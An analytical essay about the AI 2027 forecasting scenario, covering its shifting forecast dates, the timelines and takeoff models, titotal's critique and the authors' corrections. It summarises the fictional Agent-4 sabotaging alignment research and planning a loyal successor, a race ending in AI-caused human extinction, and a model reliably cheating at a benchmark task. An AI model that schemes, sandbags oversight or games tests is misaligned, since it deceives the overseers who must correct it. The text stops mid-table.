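# AI 2027's changing forecast dates and what they do to its strategic conclusions

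## What AI 2027 says about dates, speed and strategy

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it online on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027. In one of the two endings, the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since changed their forecast dates more than once, and readers have disagreed about how much of the strategic message depended on the dates.

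Five people wrote *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who had published a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts in a livelier style. Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in 2026, that he made the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication.

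Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in the preface to the book version that they wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started over, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

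### The story up to the vote

The fictional company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and in mid-2026 it is about six months ahead of the leading Chinese company, DeepCent. OpenBrain is betting on AI that is good at AI research, so that each system helps build the next. By early 2026, a system named Agent-1 lets the company make algorithmic progress 50% faster, so it makes a week and a half's worth of progress each week.

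AI 2027 calls this figure the AI R&D progress multiplier. It covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 takes to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, or compute, which AI researchers cannot speed up in the same way. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, AI progress as a whole is therefore only about five times faster.

In AI 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic work in January 2027. In February Chinese spies steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which can do all the coding that AI research requires, and runs 200,000 copies of it. These copies make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because experiments still need compute and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. Agent-4 follows in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and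 with 300,000 copies running at once, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers tried to train into it. It holds back on the alignment research that would expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. The evidence against it is circumstantial. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal states also keep flagging thoughts of deception, though such probes also raise false alarms. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. The government and the company form a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

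AI 2027 splits into two endings here. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and the military, and in mid-2030 a successor AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4, goes back to weaker systems whose reasoning humans can read, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with the committee still in control.

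### Story, models and readers

AI 2027 comes with research supplements, including forecasts of compute, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals that AI systems might acquire. Lifland told AXRP that the team did the compute forecast early and used its numbers in the story. He said the timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Those two forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones, but they mostly set out the team's reasoning after the fact.

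The story in AI 2027 was largely written before the timelines model, so an error in the model does not by itself overturn the story, and fixing the model would not produce a corrected story. For the same reason, the models give the story less independent support than a reader would guess from seeing them side by side.

Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read AI 2027, including US Vice President Vance. Many of these readers reduced the scenario to a date and a catastrophe. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, described it as the one where AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives in 2027 "and in short order kills us all". The Irish Examiner's January 2026 report, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was more careful and presented extinction as one possible ending, but it also tied the scenario to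 the automation of research by 2027. Lifland conceded that the name had helped focus attention on the year, more than the team had expected.

### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence; a fast takeoff lasts months, a slow one years. To date either of them, a forecaster needs milestones. The text of the scenario, which Manuel reposted in part on the Effective Altruism Forum, has four of them, with these dates in the race ending:

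| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does all the coding of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

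In AI 2027, AI advances from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. Its authors thought the progress it assigns to 2027 might plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, and so take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

AI 2027's authors added two milestones in later work. The automated coder (AC), which they have used since December 2025, is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder. It is AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The SAR now has a similar test: whether a company would rather rely wholly on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), their working definition of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland also told AXRP what "much better" means in the definition of superintelligence: the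 AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median human.

AI 2027 measures progress towards its coding milestones by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. METR, a research organisation, had found that time horizons were doubling every few months, and AI 2027's timelines model extends that trend until it reaches the estimated horizon needed for a superhuman coder.

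### Mode and median

A forecast of an arrival date is usually lopsided. AI cannot arrive before today, but it may take decades, so the distribution has a long tail on the right. Suppose that a forecaster gives these chances, which are invented for illustration:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
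| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| Later, with no single year above 5% | 40% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, falls in 2029. These are consistent because the forecaster who names 2027 as the most likely year still thinks AI is four times as likely to arrive in some other year. The two dates can also move separately. If the forecaster shifts six percentage points of probability from 2028 and six from 2029 to the years after 2030, the median moves beyond 2030 while the mode stays at 2027.

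When the *AI 2027* project began, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2027. It had slipped to 2028 by publication, but the team kept the story's date because they still regarded 2027 as at or near the most likely year. In the text that Manuel reposted, their modes for the superhuman coder range from 2027 to 2028 and their medians from 2028 to 2030. On 22 November 2025 they added a notice to the front page of *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their mode at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. By January 2026 those medians had moved into the 2030s.

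### Six strategic conclusions

The authors called the scenario a prediction, not a recommendation. They preferred the slowdown choice to the race choice, but repeated in the slowdown ending that they did not endorse many of its actions and that its technical assumptions were optimistic. They published their own advice in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of the single year it might take on the current course. Still, a story in which some choices end in extinction invites readers to draw strategic lessons, and *AI 2027* suggests at least six.

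1. The leader's margin over its rival is short. DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind when the committee meets. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes the margin shorter still, with two American rivals one month behind. Months on the calendar can hide a large gap in capability, though: with a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain's figure in August 2027, two months bring about four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress.

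2. Rivals will steal model weights unless companies secure them early. OpenBrain is still working towards protection against states when the theft comes, and the government's new security requirements arrive too late. The authors imagine thieves with an insider's credentials copying Agent-2 in fragments from 25 servers in under two hours.

3. Misalignment becomes most dangerous when AI does the research. Agent-3 is already misaligned and sometimes dishonest, but it does not scheme against its makers. Agent-4 does, at the moment when it is designing its own successor and running the company's cybersecurity, and when humans can barely follow its work.

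4. A slowdown is affordable only while a lead remains. In the slowdown ending OpenBrain replaces a system that speeds up algorithmic progress 70 times with one that manages 20, and by December 2027 DeepCent has drawn level. OpenBrain recovers because the President has forced its American competitors to sell it most of their compute, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent. According to Lifland, the authors tried for some time to write a good ending that would hold up if two or three months were too short to solve alignment, and could not make the geopolitics realistic.

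5. Power may pass to a very small group. Even in the hopeful ending, control of superintelligence rests with five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials. The authors regard it as an open question whether such a committee would ever give that control up.

6. Governments will have months to decide, so they must prepare beforehand. Seven months separate the superhuman coder from the committee's vote. American diplomats begin to think about what an arms-control treaty for AI would look like only in August 2027, and in December, with several ways of verifying a deal on the table, neither side trusts them enough to sign.

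All six conclusions are claims about time, but not all about the same period. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2032 and takeoff still lasts nine months, governments gain five years to prepare before takeoff but no extra time to act during it. If the coder arrives in 2027 and superintelligence takes another five years, the extra time comes during takeoff instead. Date and speed are also linked. Lifland argued on AXRP that if full coding automation arrived early, that would suggest it had taken little compute and algorithmic progress, so the remaining steps would probably take little as well. By the same reasoning, a late arrival points to a slower takeoff. Each conclusion therefore needs to be tested against a change in date, a change in speed, and a change in both.

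## April to August 2025: the timelines model, its critics and the corrections

The dates for the superhuman coder moved first. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement on the *AI 2027* site, had estimated them in two ways. One method extends the time-horizon trend from METR, where Jurkovic, then at Harvard, was a part-time intern. The other starts from a benchmark and adds the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. Professional forecasters from another group, FutureSearch, also ran the second method with their own numbers.

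Lifland and Jurkovic define the superhuman coder more precisely than the story does. The company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to carry out experiments but need not choose which ones to run.

Both methods are simulations. For each unknown quantity, the forecaster gives a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value. The program draws one value from every range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median of those dates is the within-model median. It differs from the forecaster's all-things-considered median, which also accounts for factors the model leaves out.

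### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's trend of steadily doubling time horizons looks straight on a logarithmic scale. Critics accuse the AI Futures Project of relying too heavily on straight lines, and its *Beyond The Last Horizon* replies that a straight line is a great place to start. The first method extends METR's trend in five steps.

The time-horizon forecast starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, which METR had put at 15 minutes. The two forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put it at 10 years of working time, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six months of real work would probably be enough, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people who set the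 human times were neither the best in the field nor familiar with the code. People new to METR's own code had taken 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in it than people who knew it. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers reach a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might beat people at many coding tasks long before it reaches Lifland's target.

METR had found a doubling time of 7 months for the whole period from 2019 and about 3.5 months since 2024, the latter from few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9. For future growth, Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

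In a typical run, the last step adds 4 months to the result for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better models in-house than they have released. It also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, algorithmic progress is 8.5 times faster in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times faster in Jurkovic's. They count only half of AI progress as algorithmic, so overall progress is 4.75 times faster in Lifland's estimate.

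By a rough calculation, going from 15 minutes to 10 working years of 2,000 hours each takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that would take 73 months, from March 2025 to the spring of 2031. Lifland's median from the full method was August 2027. Most of the difference comes from the last two steps, which assume that growth is superexponential and that AI speeds up research. Critics later attacked both assumptions.

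### Starting from a saturated benchmark

The second method begins with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR built to resemble the work of engineers at AI companies, such as making model-training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because a lucky guess could solve it and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. The median human scored 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic called the benchmark saturated when an AI reaches 1.5, which they took to be roughly the level of the best human.

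Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate when this would happen, and got 2026. In the simulation, however, each used his own range instead of that result. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench still cannot do an engineer's job. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each would take. These are their median estimates:

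| Gap | What the AI must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Tasks that take a person about a month, at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
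| Specialisation | The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The forecasters disagreed most about feedback loops. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time. FutureSearch noted that AI agents had done so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and that real projects rarely offer such a score. An AI in a company would also have to keep track of what dozens of colleagues want, even as it changes and nobody writes it down. Lifland thought that an AI able to handle month-long projects would already have learned to do most of this, though his estimate of the time needed to close the gap ranged from less than a month to almost four years.

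Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and Jurkovic's to about 33. The simulation then shortens these times, because AI speeds up research as the gaps close. It also halves the growth of compute from 2029, when companies may no longer be able to raise their spending as fast.

The two methods and the forecasters' overall judgements gave these median dates for the superhuman coder:

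| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland trusted the second method more because it models each gap separately instead of folding them all into a longer required horizon. His own median was still later than either method's. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that he gave some weight to the chance that the model was flawed or missing something, and some to other approaches, which mostly gave later dates. FutureSearch added about a year to its model's result because, according to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, its forecasters thought that governments might intervene and that leading companies might suffer setbacks or might not make a superhuman coder their first priority.

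*Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from the history of the second method that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so more gaps turn up once AI has crossed those on the list. The reply there was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from general ability, though it admitted that people once thought the same of chess. The row for "other" gaps is meant to cover this, but Lifland gave it 5.5 months and FutureSearch 14.7, and the data could not show which estimate was closer.

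### The ceiling on the superexponential curve

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The blogger thezvi went through the critique point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* and reprinted much of Lifland's reply. The most serious flaw titotal found is in the superexponential curve and can be seen with school algebra.

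Let the first doubling take a time T, and let each later doubling be shorter than the one before by a fraction d. With r = 1 − d, the doublings take T, Tr, Tr² and so on, and n of them take

S = T(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

Multiply this by r and subtract the result from S. All the terms cancel except the first and the last, which leaves S(1 − r) = T(1 − rⁿ). Since 1 − r is d,

S = T(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d.

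As n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so S approaches T/d but never exceeds it. With the forecast's central values, T = 4.5 months and d = 0.1, the limit is 45 months, which runs from March 2025 to December 2028. On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value, so it passes any target before that date.

The following table compares the two kinds of growth, before any adjustment for cost or for AI speeding up research:

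| Start and target | Doublings | Months at constant 4.5 | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes to 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| 1 second to 10 years | 26.1 | 117 | 42 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52.1 | 234 | just under 45 |

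If AI in March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, 900 times shorter than the real figure, the superhuman coder would arrive 44 months later under plain exponential growth but only five months later under the superexponential curve. A Reddit user ran the original code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because runs with other growth curves produced later dates. The simulation still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025.

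thezvi argued that the model did not need to work from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, because METR's measurement might be wrong by a few minutes but not by a factor of billions. He added that the probabilities of superexponential growth were meant for AI as it stood in 2025, and that a forecaster starting from a much weaker system would have chosen different ones. He agreed that the model should not have applied superexponential growth until horizons were at least minutes long. He thought the infinite result was nonsense, but an acceptable failure in a model of a singularity.

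This addresses the starting point but not the target, which really was uncertain. Lifland's target is 83 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference shifts the forecast by 29 months under constant doubling, but by only 8 on the superexponential curve. Raising Lifland's target from 10 years to 1,200 adds only 4 months. So in these runs the forecast date hardly depends on how good an AI must be to replace a company's programmers, though that would seem to be the main question.

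The forecast depends heavily on d, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. With Lifland's target, the 16.3 doublings take 51 months if d is 5% and 28 months if it is 15%. Lifland and Jurkovic fixed d at 10% in every run of the April model and gave no reason for that number, although they gave ranges for most of their other inputs.

The flaw affects only the 40–45% of runs with superexponential growth, but those runs strongly influence the median. If nearly all of them finish early, Lifland's median falls among the fastest tenth of the remaining runs, so it depends mostly on superexponential growth even though he thought such growth less likely than not.

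### The case for ever-shorter doublings

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons to expect superexponential growth. METR's data showed faster doubling since 2024, and the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller, at least for people, than the step from one-day to two-day projects.

Titotal answered the first point by saying that the recent acceleration might be noise, a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, or a move to a faster but constant doubling time. METR had warned in its own report that the gain might not last. thezvi replied that a forecaster has to give the best available estimate, not prove one exact curve, and that the model already allowed for a new constant rate. He is right about that, but a few data points since 2024 are weak support for a curve that reaches infinity within four years.

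They disagreed more deeply about the second reason. Titotal thought an amateur could do a one-week coding job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects, so Titotal thought the steps to longer tasks might be harder for AI. thezvi thought that someone who can sustain a project for a year has already solved most of the problems of a ten-year one. In his view, people struggle with ten-year projects largely because they age and their priorities change, which are not problems for AI. He saw no reason why a two-year task should be much harder than a one-year one for an AI that can recover from its own mistakes.

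This is a crux, and measurements could not settle it in 2025 because no AI had a horizon anywhere near a month. But even if thezvi is right, it does not follow that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last from 15 minutes onwards. At that rate, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes 64% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks, and nobody had measured anything of the kind. Titotal also noted that the curve later takes the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, when companies could hardly train a new AI in that time. That pace assumes no help from AI researchers, whose contribution the timelines model counts separately.

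Two further arguments appeared in footnotes. One was that superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, but Lifland and Jurkovic doubted this themselves because METR measures absolute success rates, which may keep falling as tasks get longer. The other was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If companies held older models longer before release, part of the recent acceleration comes from shorter delays, and the underlying progress was slower than it looks. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded the point.

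### Speed-ups before full automation

Even the runs that the supplement called exponential grew faster than exponentially, because in every run AI speeds up research on the way to the superhuman coder, which makes doublings shorter. In superexponential runs, doublings also shorten by design, and the two effects multiply. Titotal estimated that without the research speed-ups, Lifland's median from the benchmarks-and-gaps method would have been four years later.

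To check this part of the model, titotal ran it backwards, which implied that AI had made algorithmic progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's guess in the supplement was 3–30%. thezvi agreed that the objection was technically correct but wondered how much it mattered, since AI might help researchers little until it crosses some threshold and a great deal afterwards. He added that the model did not work that way and needed reworking.

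The cause was probably a bug, which Lifland and Jurkovic described in a note added in December 2025. The model expresses the speed of algorithmic progress as a multiple of its speed without AI, and this multiple rises from about 1.1 to 8.5. They had meant only the part above 1, the contribution of AI, to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code made the whole multiple grow exponentially. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the multiple was therefore 3.06 instead of 1.87. They estimated that the bug moved the model's median by about nine months.

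The intended formula would also have passed titotal's test. When it is run backwards, AI's contribution shrinks towards zero and the multiple approaches 1, as it should for the years before AI was any help. In the faulty version the multiple falls below 1, which implies that researchers in 2022 were slower than researchers without AI. Titotal's backward run exposed a mistake that the authors had not noticed, which is a good argument for testing forecasts against the past.

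### Past data, the published graph and other curves

titotal plotted the model's curves against METR's measurements and found a poor fit. The exponential runs doubled faster than METR's long-term trend, and the superexponential runs, with speed-ups added, bent far more sharply than the data. thezvi found the mismatch suspicious but less damning than it looked. He wrote that the curves describe an effect that lies mostly in the future, so there was no reason to expect them to match the past. But that defence also rules out using past data to support the curves, and the recent acceleration was one of the two reasons given for the superexponential curve.

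Titotal also fitted the superexponential formula to METR's data without the speed-ups. The best fit had a doubling time of 4.6 months and a d of 8.4%, close to the values that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen. The formula alone can therefore describe the past fairly well. The problem arises when the model adds the speed-ups, and thezvi also asked whether it was right to combine the two. If AI had already begun to speed up research by 2025, METR's trend would include some of that effect, and a model that extends the trend and then adds a speed-up would count that part twice.

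The graph that most readers saw showed yet another curve, which no run of the simulation had produced. *AI 2027* included a chart of time horizons rising to the superhuman coder in March 2027, and Kokotajlo and Alexander shared versions of it online as new models came out. Each doubling on the curve took 15% less time than the last, compared with 10% in the model. One version put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, twice METR's figure, and left out the two oldest models. Lifland said that the team had drawn the curve to show roughly what happens in the story, and had meant to replace it with a real run but ran out of time. He compared it with the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that it lay at the very edge of them. He apologised for this, and added that the latest models would have been slightly ahead of the prediction on a correct graph, instead of right on it.

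Titotal then drew six curves through METR's data, endorsing none of them, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' targets:

| Assumption | Jurkovic's target | Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve with speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 pace continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
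| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

Some of these curves ignore the oldest measurements and others discount the newest, but a forecaster could give a plausible reason for each choice. METR's chart had only 11 data points at the time, too few to show which curve was right. The first curve has since failed, because mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder. thezvi accepted that many curves fit, and thought that the model, if anything, understated the uncertainty. He added that dates of 2028 and 2029 are common even among simple curves that fit the past well. That is a fair reading of the table if METR's tasks measure what matters for research, which the table cannot show.

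The benchmarks-and-gaps method shares these problems, since its longest single gap is another time-horizon extrapolation. Titotal's main complaint was that the code did not use the S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, although the write-up discussed it at length. The fit also depends on a ceiling that the forecasters assumed. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve levelled off almost at once, far below the score of 1.5 that counts as saturation. The forecasters replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when known solutions score 1.0. They were surely right, but this also means that the saturation date came mostly from their judgement.

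### What the authors conceded and what they changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty. They admitted that the published graph did not represent the model, withdrew the argument about release delays, and agreed that RE-Bench might not belong in the second method. They promised to explain that the exponential runs also speed up and that the saturation dates were adjusted by hand.

Lifland and his co-authors did not concede the main conclusion. In the passages that thezvi reprints, Lifland says that if one accepts the rest of the model, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is still more than 10% likely even without built-in superexponential growth. He defended using judgement where data was missing, and called the model the "least bad" one available. The authors first replied that titotal's points would not move their overall median by much, but later added that a significant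 move was plausible.

By then Lifland had already revised the model, in an update that he dated 7 May 2025 and that appeared on the site in June. thezvi describes it as a response to a draft of titotal's critique, but Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. He estimated the effect of each change separately, in months, so the figures do not add up exactly to the total:

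| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth may start later, at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| Raising that share from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research labour | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about d | +1 | +1 |

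The largest change is to how the model converts research effort into progress. The new version assumes that each doubling of total effort yields the same amount of progress, so extra AI labour adds less as effort accumulates. A smaller change is to the superexponential curve, which drew most of the criticism. In the April version, each run either had superexponential growth from the start or never had it. Now only 25% of runs start that way, and the chance that the acceleration sets in rises with the time horizon, eventually to about 90%. Lifland's reason was that the argument that doublings get easier is much stronger for very long tasks. He thought going from 100 to 1,000 years was clearly easier than going from one day to ten, but he was less sure that going from one week to ten was easier.

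Titotal found this odd, because if the acceleration began only at long horizons, the recent uptick in METR's data no longer supported it, and the whole case rested on intuitions about tasks that no AI had yet done. The ceiling also remained, though it now applied from the moment the acceleration began. The update did reduce how much the early forecast relied on the curve. The revised models still gave a 25–40% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. The most likely year in the time-horizon method moved from 2026 to 2027.

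### Is a flawed model better than none?

Titotal had no objection to rough models as such, but complained that AI 2027 had attached one to a gripping story and presented the two as rigorous research, and that people were basing life decisions on the result. Titotal thought it better to make plans that hold up however AI develops. The economist Tyler Cowen drew a different lesson and argued that forecasts of AI doom needed traditional peer review.

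thezvi rejected both conclusions. In his view, titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, and people cannot put off their decisions until one meets them. Someone who ignores the model is still acting on some estimate, usually one that nobody has written down. And the exchange itself was the peer review that Cowen wanted, since a stranger had read the code, found errors and got the authors to fix some of them. He did agree with Thane, a commenter on LessWrong, that being the least bad model is not enough, and that a model has to reach some minimum quality to be useful at all. He thought this one did.

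Which side is right depends on what the model is for. A chance well above zero is enough reason to consider whether governments should prepare for a superhuman coder within a few years, and none of titotal's objections brings the chance close to zero. But choosing between 2027 and 2030 as the date to plan for requires a much more precise forecast than the April model could provide. One bug shifted its forecast by about nine months, and the May corrections shifted it by well over a year. Publishing the code made it possible to find these errors, which most predictions about AI don't allow. But the simulation made the forecasters' guesses look more like measurements than they were. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the top of the supplement, saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

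### METR's trial and the medians of July and August

In July 2025, Lifland moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to the corrections to the model and to "downlift". He had reached the 2031 date by adding a year to 2030, his median for the superhuman coder in the April table.

"Downlift" is the opposite of coding uplift, and it almost certainly refers to a METR trial that compared how long experienced open-source developers took over tasks with and without AI tools. The tools slowed them down by 20%, according to METR (2026), based on data from February to June 2025. The story reached the press on 10 July, judging by the coverage listed in METR's *June August 2025 progress report*.

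The trial matters for the timelines model because it tested the first step from better AI to faster AI research. The model assumed that AI tools had already sped up algorithmic progress somewhat by 2025. If they instead slow down good programmers, the feedback starts later and from a lower level. But the trial is only loosely relevant to the model, because it measured one kind of programmer on one kind of work, while the model depends on the effect on research at AI companies, where compute is also a bottleneck. Jurkovic had guessed that even a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. Similarly, a 20% slowdown among open-source developers would not translate directly into slower AI research.

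The trial also tested only the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August with more developers and newer tools, but many developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained were probably the ones who gained least from it, so METR considers the new data unreliable and likely to understate the benefit. The AI Futures Project later quoted the second experiment's result as a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, and Kokotajlo treated the lower figure as something like a lower bound. In July 2025 the first trial was thus reasonable evidence for a later date, but better tools could soon overturn it.

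Kokotajlo also moved his median for AGI, from 2028 to the end of 2029, in August 2025 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's view, though not with the exact numbers. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt thought it unlikely that AI would manage one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and unlikely that full automation of AI research would follow in time even if it did. To get from 15 minutes to a working month by then, horizons would have to double about every 3.6 months from March 2025 without a pause, roughly as fast as in METR's most recent data. He now thought most routes to full automation before 2028 would need a breakthrough that broke the trend.

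Greenblatt also saw a reason to raise the probability of full automation by 2033, because METR's trend had come to look more dependable during the year and its doubling time was fairly short. But he had considered unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, and it had not happened. He did not think the more dependable trend outweighed that disappointment.

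## The takeoff model and the dispute over how fast progress would become

The criticisms and corrections of 2025 mostly concerned when AI would take over coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, covers what happens after that. They assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and hold computing power fixed from then on, so all further progress has to come from better software. Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, a little over a year later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced this forecast, but the story's pace is based on the April 2025 version.

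### From human years to months

For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the company's human researchers would take without AI help or extra compute. They then estimate how many times faster AI would make the work (the story's AI R&D progress multiplier) and divide the human time by that number.

| Step | Human-only years (median) | 80% range | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar years (median) |
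|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 1.5 to 10 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

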